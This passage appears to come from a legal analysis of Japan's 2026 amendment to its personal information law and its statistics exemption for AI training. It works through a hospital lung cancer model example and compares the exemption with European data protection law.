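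Federated learning, which keeps the records inside each hospital, greatly reduces the harm if thieves break into the developer's systems. But the combined model can memorise a patient's notes as an ordinary one can, and the parameter changes that a hospital with few patients sends out may reveal something about those patients. Each hospital also needs computing equipment, technical staff and records in a compatible format. Secure computation hides the records during the calculation, but it also does not change what the finished model retains.

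Synthetic data consists of invented records with statistical properties similar to those of real ones. A developer could train on 200,000 imaginary patients and never receive a real record. But someone must first build the generator from real records, and a generator that has memorised a patient's record may produce a near copy of it. Synthetic data therefore has no fixed privacy guarantee unless the generator also uses differential privacy. The data may also omit rare cases or get them wrong, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to detect a rare disease.

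Output filters block a model's answers when they contain personal information. They cost little enough for a chatbot provider to use on every answer, but they leave the data in the model. They can also fail, as earlier researchers showed by bypassing commercial safeguards. A filter that looks for exact copies may miss an answer that changes a few words but still reveals a person's diagnosis. A stricter filter may block legitimate answers, such as one about a politician's publicly announced illness. Filters give almost no protection if the developer releases the model's parameters, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

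Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data after training. If someone deletes a forum post about a colleague's depression, a model trained on the post may still have it memorised, and unlearning could help the colleague. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the post, but this may be too expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters. They may stop the model from repeating the post in tests, but this doesn't prove that no trace remains. The developer also has to know which data to remove, which is difficult if the training set has been deleted to reduce the risk of leaks.

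渡邉 recommends combining several of these technologies, since some work before the handover and others during training, when the model answers, or afterwards. According to the newsletter, the witnesses' warning is a reason to protect data before training in particular. This is good advice, but combining several weak safeguards does not guarantee privacy. A hospital that leaves names in its notes, trains the model on its own premises and filters the output still depends on the filter to keep those names private.

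### Where the assumption holds

The assumption that a result no longer corresponds to particular people holds for tables with large groups and for simple statistical models calculated from many patients. It probably also holds for a well-tested model that detects disease in scans, if the developer trained it on enough patients and it outputs only a finding about the new scan. It does not hold for models that store training records.

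Comparing a trained model to an average also fails for large language models trained on raw text, even if most people in the data face little risk. A model may retain nothing distinctive about 99 people and still repeat a sentence about the hundredth. The witnesses were right that training alone does not anonymise data, but their argument does not show that every trained model is personal information. The low extraction rates count against treating every model as a copy of its training data.

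The law must still classify each project as creating statistics or as something else. The commission's secretariat describes qualifying AI models as those that have had the link to specific individuals removed, and its draft would also require developers to prevent the source data from being restored. If one memorised sentence is enough to disqualify a model, few large language models trained on raw text could safely rely on the exemption. If memorisation doesn't matter as long as the developer intended the model to learn general patterns, a model could qualify even if it reveals patients' diagnoses.

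A workable standard would test the model's behaviour. For example, the commission could expect developers of language models to compare how a model behaves on training records and on records held back from training, test the most sensitive and most repeated passages separately, and set stricter limits for models they plan to release for download. Developers would have to pay for these tests, but a project that cannot afford them is a poor candidate for receiving named medical records without consent.

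## Since July 2026, writing the detailed rules

The commission could include a test of this kind in the rules it has been drafting since the summer. The government promulgated the Act on 17 July 2026, but nobody can use its statistics exemption yet. The Diet left the commission to decide which AI projects qualify for it and what companies must publish about them.

### When the changes take effect

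The Act comes into force in stages, which 渡邉 sets out as follows.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions that let the government prepare cabinet orders and rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Changes to criminal penalties, and the ban on lying to a seller under the opt-out procedure |
| A date the cabinet will choose, by 16 July 2028 | The statistics exemption, surcharges, and the new rules on facial data and contractors |

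The last possible date is 16 July 2028 because the Act's two-year period includes the day of promulgation. A&O Shearman gives 17 July, which is one day late.

The criminal provisions can start early because prosecutors need few detailed rules to apply them.

The exemption and the surcharge take effect in the same stage, so there will be no period when companies can share data under the looser rules without risking a surcharge. The surcharge does not apply to conduct before then. A broker that unlawfully sells a list for 30 million yen in May 2027 will not have to pay that money as a surcharge, even if the commission discovers the sale in 2029.

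### The July roadmap and the August list

Two weeks after promulgation, on 31 July, the commission took up a paper on its next steps, which appears in the government's data catalogue as e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律の成立を受けた個人情報保護委員会の今後の取組(案)について* (2026). The commission also published a roadmap. Hirokazu Yoshida's *改正個人情報保護法に備える* (2026), a guide for companies' IT departments, gives its expected dates:

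- From September 2026, the commission drafts and debates the cabinet orders and commission rules.
- From January to March 2027, the public can comment on them.
- From spring 2027, the government and the commission promulgate them.
- In autumn 2027, the public can comment on the guidelines.

On this timetable, companies should have the binding rules about a year before the latest possible starting date. They may get the final guidelines only a few months before that date, since the commission will need time to consider the comments and revise its draft. If the cabinet chose an earlier starting date, that period would be even shorter.

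The order matters because the guidelines will answer some of the hardest questions. In late August the commission published a list of what each layer of rules will cover, catalogued in e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). For the statistics exemption it divides the work this way:

| Layer | What it will settle |
|---|---|
| Cabinet order | Nothing |
| Commission rules | Which kinds of statistics and AI development pose little risk to individuals, and what the parties must publish and how |
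| Guidelines and published answers | General explanations and examples, including when a developer needs the data |

The entry for cabinet orders is blank, which gives the commission unusual control over the exemption. Ministers will set the method for calculating surcharges, but they have no formal role in deciding which AI projects qualify for the exemption. Matsumoto can promise to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop AI, but the commission, an independent regulator, will decide how much the exemption contributes to that goal.

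Leaving the necessity test to guidelines is harder to defend. The Act lets a hospital give a developer only the information it needs, and the government relied on this condition when it refused to require hospitals to remove names. Guidelines show how the commission reads the Act, but they don't bind a court. Hospitals will wait longest for the explanation they most need, and it will have the least legal force. The commission could put the necessity test into its binding rules and leave only the examples to guidelines.

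Yoshida advises companies to find out now which contracts and internal rules they will have to change, and to wait for the commission before settling the wording. A hospital might start by finding out where its systems store patients' names, since it will need to know this under almost any version of the rules.

### The draft of 1 October

The commission's secretariat put forward detailed proposals on the exemption on 1 October, in the second of a series of papers on the orders and rules. The paper also covers contractors and leak reports. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*, reports that it is 53 pages long and presents each proposal as a question for the commission. In several of the questions, the secretariat invites the commission's members to suggest items it left out. The proposals could therefore change when the commission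 discusses them and again after the public comments.

#### Four safeguards

The commission's secretariat would count the making of statistics or an AI model as statistics creation only if the results have no link to specific individuals and the organisation has four safeguards in place:

1. It guards against use of the data for other purposes.
2. It guards against unlawful sharing with third parties.
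3. It keeps the data secure and prevents anyone from restoring the source data.
4. It deletes data that it no longer needs.

The Act already forbids other uses and most sharing. The draft would also require developers to take steps in advance to prevent them. For example, a developer might keep the records in a system that its sales staff cannot open and require a manager's approval before anyone copies a file out of it.

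Preventing restoration is the safeguard most relevant to AI models. A developer can easily forbid its staff and customers to reconstruct patients' records, but it is much harder to show that a customer could not get a record out of the model by accident. If the commission accepts a contractual ban as enough, the safeguard will do little about records the model has memorised. If it expects tests on the finished model, some developers may discover only after training that their project doesn't qualify.

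A hospital has to know whether a project counts as statistics creation before it hands over any records, but nobody can test the model until it is built. The commission could solve this by judging the handover on the developer's plans and equipment, then forbidding the developer to release a model that fails its tests.

The duty to delete also depends on how a developer describes its project. A company that announces "developing a diagnostic model" should have little reason to keep the records once the model is finished, but one that announces "developing, maintaining and improving" the model could argue that it needs them for as long as it sells the product. Developers have good reasons to keep some data, such as finding out why a model missed a tumour. A fixed review date would let them do this without keeping the data indefinitely.

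Making the safeguards part of the definition could also expose data suppliers to surcharges for a developer's poor security, even though the government deliberately left security failures off the list of violations that carry surcharges. If a developer has no proper security, its work does not count as statistics creation under the draft. A hospital that sold it records may then have shared personal data without the necessary consent, which is on the list. The hospital could owe a surcharge unless it had taken reasonable care, while the developer might owe nothing because it received no payment for neglecting security. The commission should make clear which party is responsible for a missing safeguard.

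#### A notice that people can find

The secretariat proposes that the parties publish their notices transparently and in an easily searchable form. According to Rijo, each arrangement would appear on one web page that names both parties and that search engines can read.

This would stop a company from hiding the notice in a long privacy policy or behind a login. A patient who searches for a hospital's name and "AI" should have a fair chance of finding the notice. But most patients will never think to search, and a journalist or consumer organisation looking for questionable projects may not know which companies to look for. A central register would serve them better than thousands of separate pages. The commission has a reason to create one, because the Diet committees asked it to keep track of projects and publish what people need to know.

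Publicity also creates a security risk. If a page announces that a small company holds the medical records of 80,000 people, criminals can use it to find those records. In its description, the company can explain the purpose and the kinds of data without saying how many records it has or where it stores them.

#### The agreement and the data to leave out

Besides the written agreement that the Act requires, the secretariat considers it desirable for the provider to check and record what statistics or model the recipient plans to create, what data items it needs, and what safeguards it has in place.

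These records would be voluntary, but a provider without them would find it difficult to show reasonable care if the recipient misused the data.

The draft bars a provider from handing over data only if the data is high-risk, unneeded and not technically difficult to remove. This is more precise than the Act's general requirement of need, but it may be more lenient. For example, the draft does not bar a hospital from sending harmless information that the developer has no use for, such as old bed numbers, but the Act's wording suggests that the hospital should leave it out.

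The table separates what the Diet has decided from what the commission can still change.

| Subject | Settled by the Act | Proposed in October |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Analysis of a large body of information that produces general results and poses little risk | The four safeguards as part of the test |
| Public notice | Names of the parties and a description of the project, before the handover | A page that is easy to search |
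| Agreement | A written statement that the handover is under Article 30-2(5) | A record of the planned result, the data needed and the safeguards, as good practice |
| Data sent | Only what the recipient needs for statistics creation | No risky, unneeded data that the provider can remove without technical difficulty |
| After the handover | No use beyond the published project, and no passing on under the exemption | Deletion of data that is no longer needed |

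### Three hospitals and a lung cancer model

Suppose the exemption is in force and the commission has adopted the October proposals. A company wants to build a model that estimates the chance of lung cancer from a chest scan. Hospital A has scans and doctors' notes for 40,000 patients, Hospital B for 25,000 and Hospital C for 15,000. The company will own the model and sell it to other hospitals. It offers to pay 400 yen per patient, so Hospital A would receive 16 million yen, Hospital B 10 million and Hospital C 6 million.

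#### From plan to finished model

1. The company defines the project and checks that commission rules allow this kind of development. It cannot work as the hospitals' contractor, because the model will be its own product.

2. The company sets up the four safeguards before it receives any records. It creates a separate storage system for the training team, blocks copying to other systems, plans tests for memorised records and sets a date for reviewing what it can delete.

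3. The company tells the hospitals which data it needs and why. Its list includes the scans, the confirmed diagnosis, the patient's age, sex and smoking history, and the parts of the notes that describe the lungs.

4. Each hospital removes what the project does not need. It deletes names and addresses from its database and from the information attached to each scan file. It also runs the notes through software that masks names.

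5. Each hospital examines the company's plans and signs its own agreement. 渡邉 recommends terms that limit the permitted uses, let the provider audit the recipient, require the recipient to report problems, and allow the provider to end the arrangement after a violation.

6. All four organisations publish their notices. Each hospital names itself and the company, and the company names itself and all three hospitals. 渡邉 suggests including a duty to discuss the wording in the contract, since the two sides' descriptions should match.

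7. Each hospital sends its records directly to the company. Hospital A cannot use the exemption to collect the other hospitals' records and forward them.

8. The company trains and tests the model, deletes the records it no longer needs, and keeps its notice online for as long as it holds the rest.

9. The company sells the model. A hospital that buys it runs it on its own patients under the APPI's ordinary rules.

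No one asks the 80,000 patients for permission at any stage, and no one has to write to them. A patient of Hospital A could learn about the project from a notice such as this:

> Hospital A provides medical records to Company X for developing an AI model that estimates whether a chest scan shows lung cancer. The records consist of scans, diagnoses and doctors' notes from 2018 to 2027. Company X will not use them for any other purpose. The hospital's privacy office handles questions and complaints.

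The Act does not require all these details. For data collected from public sources, 渡邉 expects notices to also give the source, the kinds of information, whether anyone else will receive the data, and a contact point. The same details would be useful here. Without the dates, for instance, someone who last visited the hospital in 2012 could not tell that the project excluded them.

The fourth step leaves the hospitals with the most difficult judgements. The table applies the draft's three conditions to five items in their records.

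| Item | High risk? | Unneeded? | Easy to remove? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses in a database | Yes | Yes | Yes | The hospital must remove them |
| A name in the information attached to a scan | Yes | Yes | Usually | The hospital must normally remove it |
| Names within doctors' notes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | It depends on how difficult removal is |
| Smoking history | Possibly | No | Yes | The hospital may send it |
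| Old bed numbers | No | Yes | Yes | The draft test does not forbid sending them, but the Act may |

Removal may be "technically difficult" for some hospitals but not others. Hospital A might have an IT department that can mask names in notes within a week, while Hospital C has one technician and no suitable software. If the commission judges difficulty by each hospital's own resources, patients of the worst-equipped hospital will get the least protection. It would be better to judge difficulty by whether suitable software is available at a reasonable cost, since the company wants the records and could pay for Hospital C to use it.

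The three hospitals may also have some patients in common. If the same person's scans appear in both the training data and the test data, the model may seem more accurate than it is. The company therefore has a legitimate reason to recognise repeat patients, but it can do so without their names. The hospitals could replace each patient's details with a code calculated in the same way at all three. The commission still has to decide whether the exemption permits this kind of matching.

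#### Hospital C sends too much

Suppose Hospital C hurriedly exports its whole patient database, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. The project needs none of these, and deleting the columns would have taken a few minutes. The handover falls outside the exemption, so the hospital has shared the personal data of 15,000 people without the required consent.

The published notice and signed agreement do not fix this. The commission could recommend that Hospital C tell its patients and make sure the company deletes the surplus data. The hospital could also owe a surcharge of 6 million yen, the amount it received. It took no care and the violation affected more than 1,000 people, so the remaining condition is that the harm must be significant. Hospital C would have a reasonable defence if the company noticed the names the same day and deleted them before anyone used them, but a much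 weaker one if thieves stole them a month later.

According to Yoshida, a business that reports its own violation can have the surcharge halved, unless it reports after an investigation has begun and it can foresee an order. With the surcharge halved, Hospital C would owe 3 million yen. The mistake should not affect Hospitals A and B, which made separate handovers under their own agreements.

#### The company finds patients for a drug trial

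Suppose all three hospitals do everything correctly, but their software misses some of the names in the notes. A drug company offers the developer 40 million yen to find people who might join a trial of a new lung cancer drug. The developer searches the notes and gives the company the names of 300 patients.

This breaks the limits on both use and sharing. The ban covers new uses even when they are beneficial, as the trial might be for some of the 300. Patients may have told only their doctors about their illness, and a call from a drug company would show them that someone else knows.

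It is arguable whether the violation involves 300 patients or 80,000. The developer passed on only 300 names, which is below the 1,000-person threshold for a surcharge, but it searched the records of all 80,000 patients to find them, which was also a forbidden use. If the commission can count everyone whose records the developer searched, it can demand the 40 million yen. The amount falls to 20 million if the developer reports itself in time, and rises to 60 million if it has received a surcharge order within the past ten years, based on Yoshida's figure of a 50 per cent increase for repeat violations. If the commission can count only the 300, it cannot impose a surcharge.

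The hospitals could lawfully arrange the same recruitment, as long as their stated purposes cover it. They would search their own records and ask suitable patients whether they want to hear about the trial. The drug company would learn a patient's name only after the patient agreed.

### Security guidelines and public bodies

On 28 October the commission approved a draft revision of its guidance on keeping personal data secure, according to 日本時事新聞's online news report *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* (2026). The commission took public comments on the draft from 29 October to 27 November. The revision would add several methods to the commission's examples of good practice, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and tighter limits on accounts with administrator powers. The commission would also tell businesses, as a general rule,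 not to reuse IDs and passwords.

These examples apply to businesses generally, including those using the exemption, which have the same security duties. A company that stored the three hospitals' records behind one shared password would find it harder to argue that it had proper safeguards. But the draft lists these methods only as examples, so it does not make each of them compulsory.

The same news report shows why the commission acted. Businesses reported 830 leaks caused by unauthorised access in the first half of October. In the previous fiscal year, the commission received an average of about 810 reports of all kinds per half-month. A single attack on a shared service can produce many reports, so two weeks of data do not establish a trend. But the figures suggest that a hospital should take a data recipient's security at least as seriously as the recipient's promises about how it will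 use the data.

The commission also announced a study group on personal data held by ministries and local governments. 日本時事新聞's *行政の個人情報、「縦割り」の扱いを見直しへ* (2026) reports that the group's 12 members will reconsider the practice of keeping data within separate departments, aiming for wider use of data and AI. They expect to publish interim findings in autumn 2027, when the commission also plans to take comments on its guidelines for the new Act. The commission may therefore be discussing how public bodies could share more data before anyone has seen how the 2026 exemption works.

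### A separate plan to add penalties to the AI law

Japan also has a separate AI law, which the Diet enacted in May 2025. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's powers under that law and introduce penalties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press thinks the government has companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

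The AI law mainly aims to promote the use of AI, and it currently lets the government investigate AI providers and give them guidance. The APPI applies to organisations that handle personal information, whether or not they use AI, and its penalties do not depend on the AI bill.

The lung cancer company would come under the APPI as soon as it received a patient's record, but the proposed duty on cyberattacks would probably not apply to it, because its model only reads chest scans. If a criminal used a general AI service to break into Hospital B, the provider of that service might have breached the revised AI law even if it had never handled a patient's record. Hospital B would be responsible under the APPI for its own security and would have to report the leak to the commission.

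A company such as OpenAI could have duties under both laws. The APPI would govern the personal information it collects to train a model, and the revised AI law would govern its precautions against attacks that use the finished service. Complying with one law would not excuse breaking the other. The outline, as Jiji Press reports it, does not change the rules on when a developer needs consent to use someone's data.

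## Foreign companies, transfers abroad and European law

The APPI binds a company abroad to the extent that it handles information about individuals in Japan in connection with providing goods or services to people there, according to PwC Legal Japan. The law therefore applies to OpenAI, which is based in California but serves people in Japan. An American developer that offers a chatbot in Japan and trains it on Japanese web pages is also covered. A Brazilian laboratory that collects the same pages for a model it offers only in Brazil probably is not, so it needs neither consent under the APPI nor the statistics exemption.

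According to 渡邉's digest of the Diet debate, the government confirmed that foreign companies can also use the exemption, but said they must have arrangements for complying with Japanese law. In its resolution, the upper house committee asked the commission to monitor the public notices of both foreign and Japanese companies. Although the commission can read notices on foreign websites, patients in Japan may struggle with those in English. In 2023 the commission told OpenAI to state its purposes in Japanese, and its new rules could require the same of anyone using the exemption.

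### Sending records to a developer abroad

Suppose a hospital in Osaka wants to give chest scans to a developer in Singapore. Under the ordinary rules, if the developer has a system for meeting standards equivalent to the APPI's, the hospital needs only the consent required for a recipient in Japan. The exemption removes that consent too, but the developer must still have the system. This requirement matters because a Singapore company that sells nothing in Japan may be outside the APPI, and the hospital can hold it to similar duties by contract.

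After sending the scans, the hospital must make sure that the developer keeps up the equivalent protection, and must publish information about the arrangement. 渡邉 notes that Article 28(3), the usual rule for such transfers, does not apply. Under that rule, people can ask the sender what it is doing to keep their data safe abroad. Publication will reach some patients who would never have asked, but patients with a particular worry lose the right to an individual answer.

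The commission's rules will define what counts as an adequate system. In December 2025 the commission made this easier to show for ordinary transfers by changing its guidelines to accept certification under the Global CBPR system, an international privacy scheme that began operating in June 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *個人情報保護委員会：グローバル CBPR認証による個人データの海外移転を認めるガイドライン改正* (2026). If the commission accepts the same certificate under the exemption, large foreign developers could qualify with little extra work. But a general privacy certificate is weak evidence here, because certification does not test whether a particular model can reproduce a patient's notes. The commission could accept the certificate as evidence of security and still expect the developer to show the safeguards specific to creating statistics.

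A Japanese developer that has received the hospital's records cannot pass them to another company for that company's own use, but it can send them abroad to a contractor, such as an American cloud provider. In its October paper, the commission's secretariat lists three duties for such transfers: the contractor must have the equivalent system, the developer must make sure that the protection continues, and the developer must publish information. The same duties apply to public sensitive information that the developer collected from the web.

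The government told the Diet that the exemption does not relax the existing rules for companies that train models on foreign clouds. If a foreign government might gain access to the data, the company must either inform the people concerned and obtain their consent, or manage the risk through contracts and supervision. The exemption is designed to spare companies from asking, for example, 80,000 patients for consent, so they will rely on contracts. But a contract with a Japanese customer does not excuse a cloud provider from obeying its own country's courts. Encryption with keys held in Japan protects records in storage, but ordinary training requires decrypting them. Training in Japan is safer for the most sensitive records, though it may cost more.

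### Fears of data leaving Japan

According to 渡邉's digest, members of several parties, including the Democratic Party for the People in the lower house and Sanseito in the upper house, raised concerns about who might receive the data. They asked whether businesses linked to foreign intelligence services could take part, whether Japan would become a "digital colony", and whether it needed a law requiring agents of foreign governments to register.

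The government replied that the transfer rules stay in force, that recipients must keep data secure, and that the commission would work with ministries and foreign regulators to prevent an uncontrolled outflow of data. It also said the state would withhold its own data where release would harm the public interest. It did not plan, for now, to require reciprocity by refusing data to companies from countries that refuse it to Japanese companies.

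This reply deals better with careless companies than with hostile ones. A business that secretly works for an intelligence service can sign the agreement, publish the notice and obtain a certificate. The promise about the public interest covers data held by the state. A private hospital decides for itself whether to trust a foreign developer, without an intelligence service to consult. The APPI is a privacy law, and its transfer rules focus on how a recipient protects data and give little weight to who owns the recipient.

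Enforcement abroad is another weakness. The commission would deliver a surcharge order to a foreign company through a Japanese consulate. The state could seize any assets the company had in Japan under the rules on civil enforcement, but officials acknowledged that collecting the money would be difficult if it had none.

How easily Japan can enforce a surcharge order against a foreign company depends on the company's ties to Japan. A large chatbot provider wants to keep its Japanese customers, and the state might be able to seize what they owe it. A Tokyo subsidiary may help the state less than expected, because the parent that broke the rules does not own the subsidiary's property. A data broker with no office, customers or bank account in Japan could probably ignore the order. In that case the commission has the most leverage over the Japanese organization that supplied the data. A hospital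 that sold records to such a broker and simply believed its promises could face a surcharge itself, so it has a strong reason to check a foreign buyer more carefully than a domestic one.

### Notice to the government before sharing

The government now plans to address the security risk in a different law. On 5 October 2026 the Thai news agency InfoQuest relayed a Kyodo News report that organisations holding large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the government before giving it to a third party. The plan would amend the Economic Security Promotion Act, which took effect in 2022 and covers supply chains, critical technology and equipment used in essential infrastructure.

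The idea had been developing alongside the privacy reform. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a study of changes to the Economic Security Promotion Act in November 2025, and the government wanted stronger data security because organisations were using cloud services more widely, according to MLex's *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise* (2025). An expert panel's proposals in February 2026 included safeguards for sensitive data, according to MLex's *Japan to amend Economic Security Promotion Act to address emerging risks* (2026). The government was therefore preparing to monitor more closely where medical data went while also making it easier to share.

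According to the October report, the plan has these features:

- It covers medical histories, location data, biometric data such as fingerprints and facial recognition data, genetic data and financial transactions.
- The duty depends on how much data an organisation holds, and officials expect it to apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals.
- It also applies when an organisation stores the data with an outside cloud service or data centre.
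- The government is considering a system for deciding whether to allow a transfer, based mainly on national security.

The government fears that hostile actors abroad could use AI to search large data sets for ways to monitor or blackmail people involved in important decisions. An expert panel was due to start discussing the system in late October, along with penalties for organisations that fail to notify. The government aims to submit a bill to the ordinary Diet session in 2027.

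If the plan becomes law, it could restrict the statistics exemption where it is most useful, for large collections of medical records. The APPI does not require a hospital group with records of 2 million patients to get official approval before supplying scans to an AI developer, but the security law might require the group to notify the government first and wait for an answer. As reported, the duty concerns third parties in general, so it could apply even if the developer is Japanese.

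Such a check would partly answer the objection that nobody examines recipients in advance. It would not replace a privacy check, because officials would be looking for threats to national security, and a start-up that posed none might pass even if it handled data carelessly. Smaller hospitals would probably fall below the threshold. The plan would not cover web crawls either, because a developer that copies public pages does not receive them from an organisation that could notify anyone.

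### Training the same model in Europe

If a developer in Osaka and another in Lyon both crawl the web to train a language model, each might collect a forum post in which someone describes a named colleague's depression. Once the exemption takes effect, the Osaka developer can keep the post without the colleague's consent if it meets the conditions for statistics creation. The Lyon developer has to pass two tests under the GDPR.

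Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer first needs a legal ground for handling personal data. Consent is impractical for a web crawl, so developers usually rely on legitimate interests under Article 6. The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. Those people can object, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Japanese law does not require this balancing for ordinary personal information.

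The second test concerns sensitive data, including health data. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids its use unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It would apply if the colleague had knowingly written about the illness for everyone to read, but not if someone else wrote the post. Japanese developers face a similar problem under the old APPI.

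The EU's Court of Justice made the difficulty worse in a 2023 case about Meta. It held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item can bring the whole collection under the ban unless an exception applies. Almost any large web crawl contains at least one sensitive item. In May 2025, however, a German appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, although some of those posts were bound to contain sensitive information about other people. European developers therefore continue large crawls under legal uncertainty, as careful Japanese developers did before the reform.

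The GDPR's reasoning on statistics resembles Japan's. It treats statistics as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. Its explanatory text adds that the results must be aggregate data, and that nobody may use them to support decisions about a particular person. Article 2(13) of the APPI draws nearly the same line between information about a group and information about individuals. The two laws differ on sensitive data. The GDPR's exception for research and statistics applies only on the basis of EU or national law that contains suitable safeguards, so a company cannot invoke it merely by declaring that its project is statistical. In Japan, the APPI itself provides the legal basis, and it covers commercial AI development in every industry.

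For ordinary data, Japan is stricter than Europe in one respect. Japanese retail chains that pool customer records under the statistics exemption are not allowed to use them for anything else. French chains that pool records for a forecasting model may be able to rely on legitimate interests, which they can also do for many projects unrelated to statistics. They could later use the pooled data for a new purpose if it was compatible with the original one.

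The opposite is true of hospital records. A European developer that wants identifiable scans and notes generally needs the patients' explicit consent or a legal exception, such as one for research. The EU is creating another route through the European Health Data Space, a regulation that took effect in 2025 and whose main rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029. Developers will be able to apply to a public body for a permit to train algorithms on health data. They will have to work inside a secure computing environment, normally with anonymised or pseudonymised records, and patients will have a right to opt out. Europe will therefore open hospital data to AI developers less than a year after the latest date on which Japan's revision can take effect, but with an official check and the removal of names. Opposition members of the Diet asked for both safeguards without success.

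### The European board's opinion on trained models

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on trained AI models in December 2024. Ireland's regulator had asked when a model counts as anonymous, when developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The board held that training does not always remove personal data. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from it, or that a user could obtain such data through ordinary questions, intentionally or not. This assessment must consider all the means that someone might reasonably use. The board did not define "very unlikely" as a percentage. It expected regulators to look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used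 methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests for memorisation and membership inference.

Japan's government took a more forgiving position in the Diet. According to 渡邉's newsletter on the promulgated Act, the government said that a developer that had taken the necessary steps and reasonable technical measures would not automatically break the exemption's rules, or face a surcharge, if some connection to individuals remained, for example through rare combinations of attributes or membership inference. It also said that no general technique can prove a model has completely lost the personal information it learned, and gave this as a reason for relying on guidelines and later investigations instead of prior review or outside audits.

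Japan and Europe would treat a model that reveals personal data differently. Suppose a developer filters its data well and tests its model properly, but a user later finds a prompt that makes the model reveal a patient's diagnosis. In Japan, the developer's efforts would count strongly in its favour. In Europe, the model would not be anonymous, despite those efforts, if such disclosures were reasonably likely. The GDPR would then still apply, and the developer would need a legal ground to run or license the model.

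Europe's test is stricter on this point but less drastic in one way, because a European developer can train lawfully and still end up with a model that contains personal data, as long as it has a legal ground for both stages. Under the Japanese exemption, the developer is entitled to the hospital's records only if the project counts as statistics creation. Japan's regulators therefore have a reason to be lenient about small amounts of memorisation, since a strict reading would make the whole transfer unlawful in retrospect. If the APPI separated the lawfulness of training from the status of the finished model, the commission could be strict about leaks without making the original transfers unlawful.

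The board said that developers could rely on legitimate interests after a proper balancing test. The outcome depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and on measures such as leaving out certain websites or letting people opt out before training starts. The opinion did not settle how developers can comply with the separate ban on sensitive data.

The board said that regulators could fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully and, in serious cases, order it to erase the data set or even the model. It also said that a company deploying someone else's model should check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The Japanese exemption puts duties on those who supply and receive training data, but has no similar rule for a hospital that buys the finished model.

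### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Two of the proposed amendments concern AI directly.

The first change would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, where appropriate. They would still have to weigh people's rights and give people an unconditional right to object. The second change would create an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. A developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it later found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. These steps follow almost the same order as those in the Japanese commission's 2023 warning to OpenAI.

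Another proposed change to the GDPR would narrow its definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could. This would bring the GDPR somewhat closer to the APPI, under which the definition also depends on what the holder itself can identify. In February 2026, the EU's privacy regulators urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it would take too much data out of the GDPR's protection.

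These proposals have no legal force, and developers cannot use the new exception, until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a final text, which could differ from the first draft. In his May 2026 interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, Katsuya Uga nevertheless mentioned the Omnibus, along with the Trump administration's strong support for AI development, when he described the international context of Japan's exemption.

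The table compares the exemption with the current GDPR and with the Commission's proposal.

| Question | Japan's exemption | GDPR | Omnibus proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer keep a web post about someone else's illness? | Yes, for statistics creation | Usually no clear exception | Yes, if it tried to avoid such data and cannot reasonably remove it |
| Can it obtain named hospital records without consent? | Yes, subject to doctors' confidentiality | Only under an exception such as research | Probably little change |
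| Can people object? | No general right | Yes, but the company can refuse for compelling reasons | Yes, without conditions, if it relies on legitimate interests for AI |
| Can it use the data for a related purpose? | No | Yes, if the purpose is compatible | Yes, if the purpose is compatible |
| Can it pass the data on? | Not if it received the data from a supplier. If it collected public sensitive information itself, it may supply it to others for statistics creation | Yes, with a legal ground | Yes, with a legal ground |

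Japanese and European law are converging most on web crawls, where both are moving towards letting developers keep sensitive information that they did not seek and could not reasonably filter out. They remain far apart on hospital records, because the proposed European exception covers sensitive data that incidentally remains in a large data set, and a developer that asks a hospital for 40,000 medical histories is plainly seeking sensitive data.

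Takashi Nakazaki, a lawyer at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, argues in his IAPP analysis that it is more useful to ask which APPI rules become looser and which tighter than whether Japan is moving closer to Europe. He points out that Japan has not adopted the GDPR's general requirement of a legal ground, and the two laws do differ in structure. But their similar obligations still help a company that trains one model and offers it in both Japan and Europe. The company can filter sensitive data, test the model for memorisation and document both steps once, then use the results for both markets. It will still need a way for Europeans to object and a separate notice for Japan.

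### The EU's adequacy decision

In January 2019 the European Commission decided that Japan protects personal data adequately, so companies in the EU can send personal data to businesses in Japan much as they would to another EU country, without special contracts or official permission. Japan recognised the EU's protections at the same time, so Japanese companies do not need separate consent to send data to the EU.

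The decision covers businesses subject to the APPI. It excludes certain recipients, such as news organisations and religious or political bodies, when they handle data for purposes that the APPI exempts. Japan also agreed to extra rules for data from Europe. These require Japanese companies to treat information about a European's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, although the APPI's own list does not include it. Japan's commission runs a dispute procedure for people in the EU whose data has been sent to Japan under the decision.

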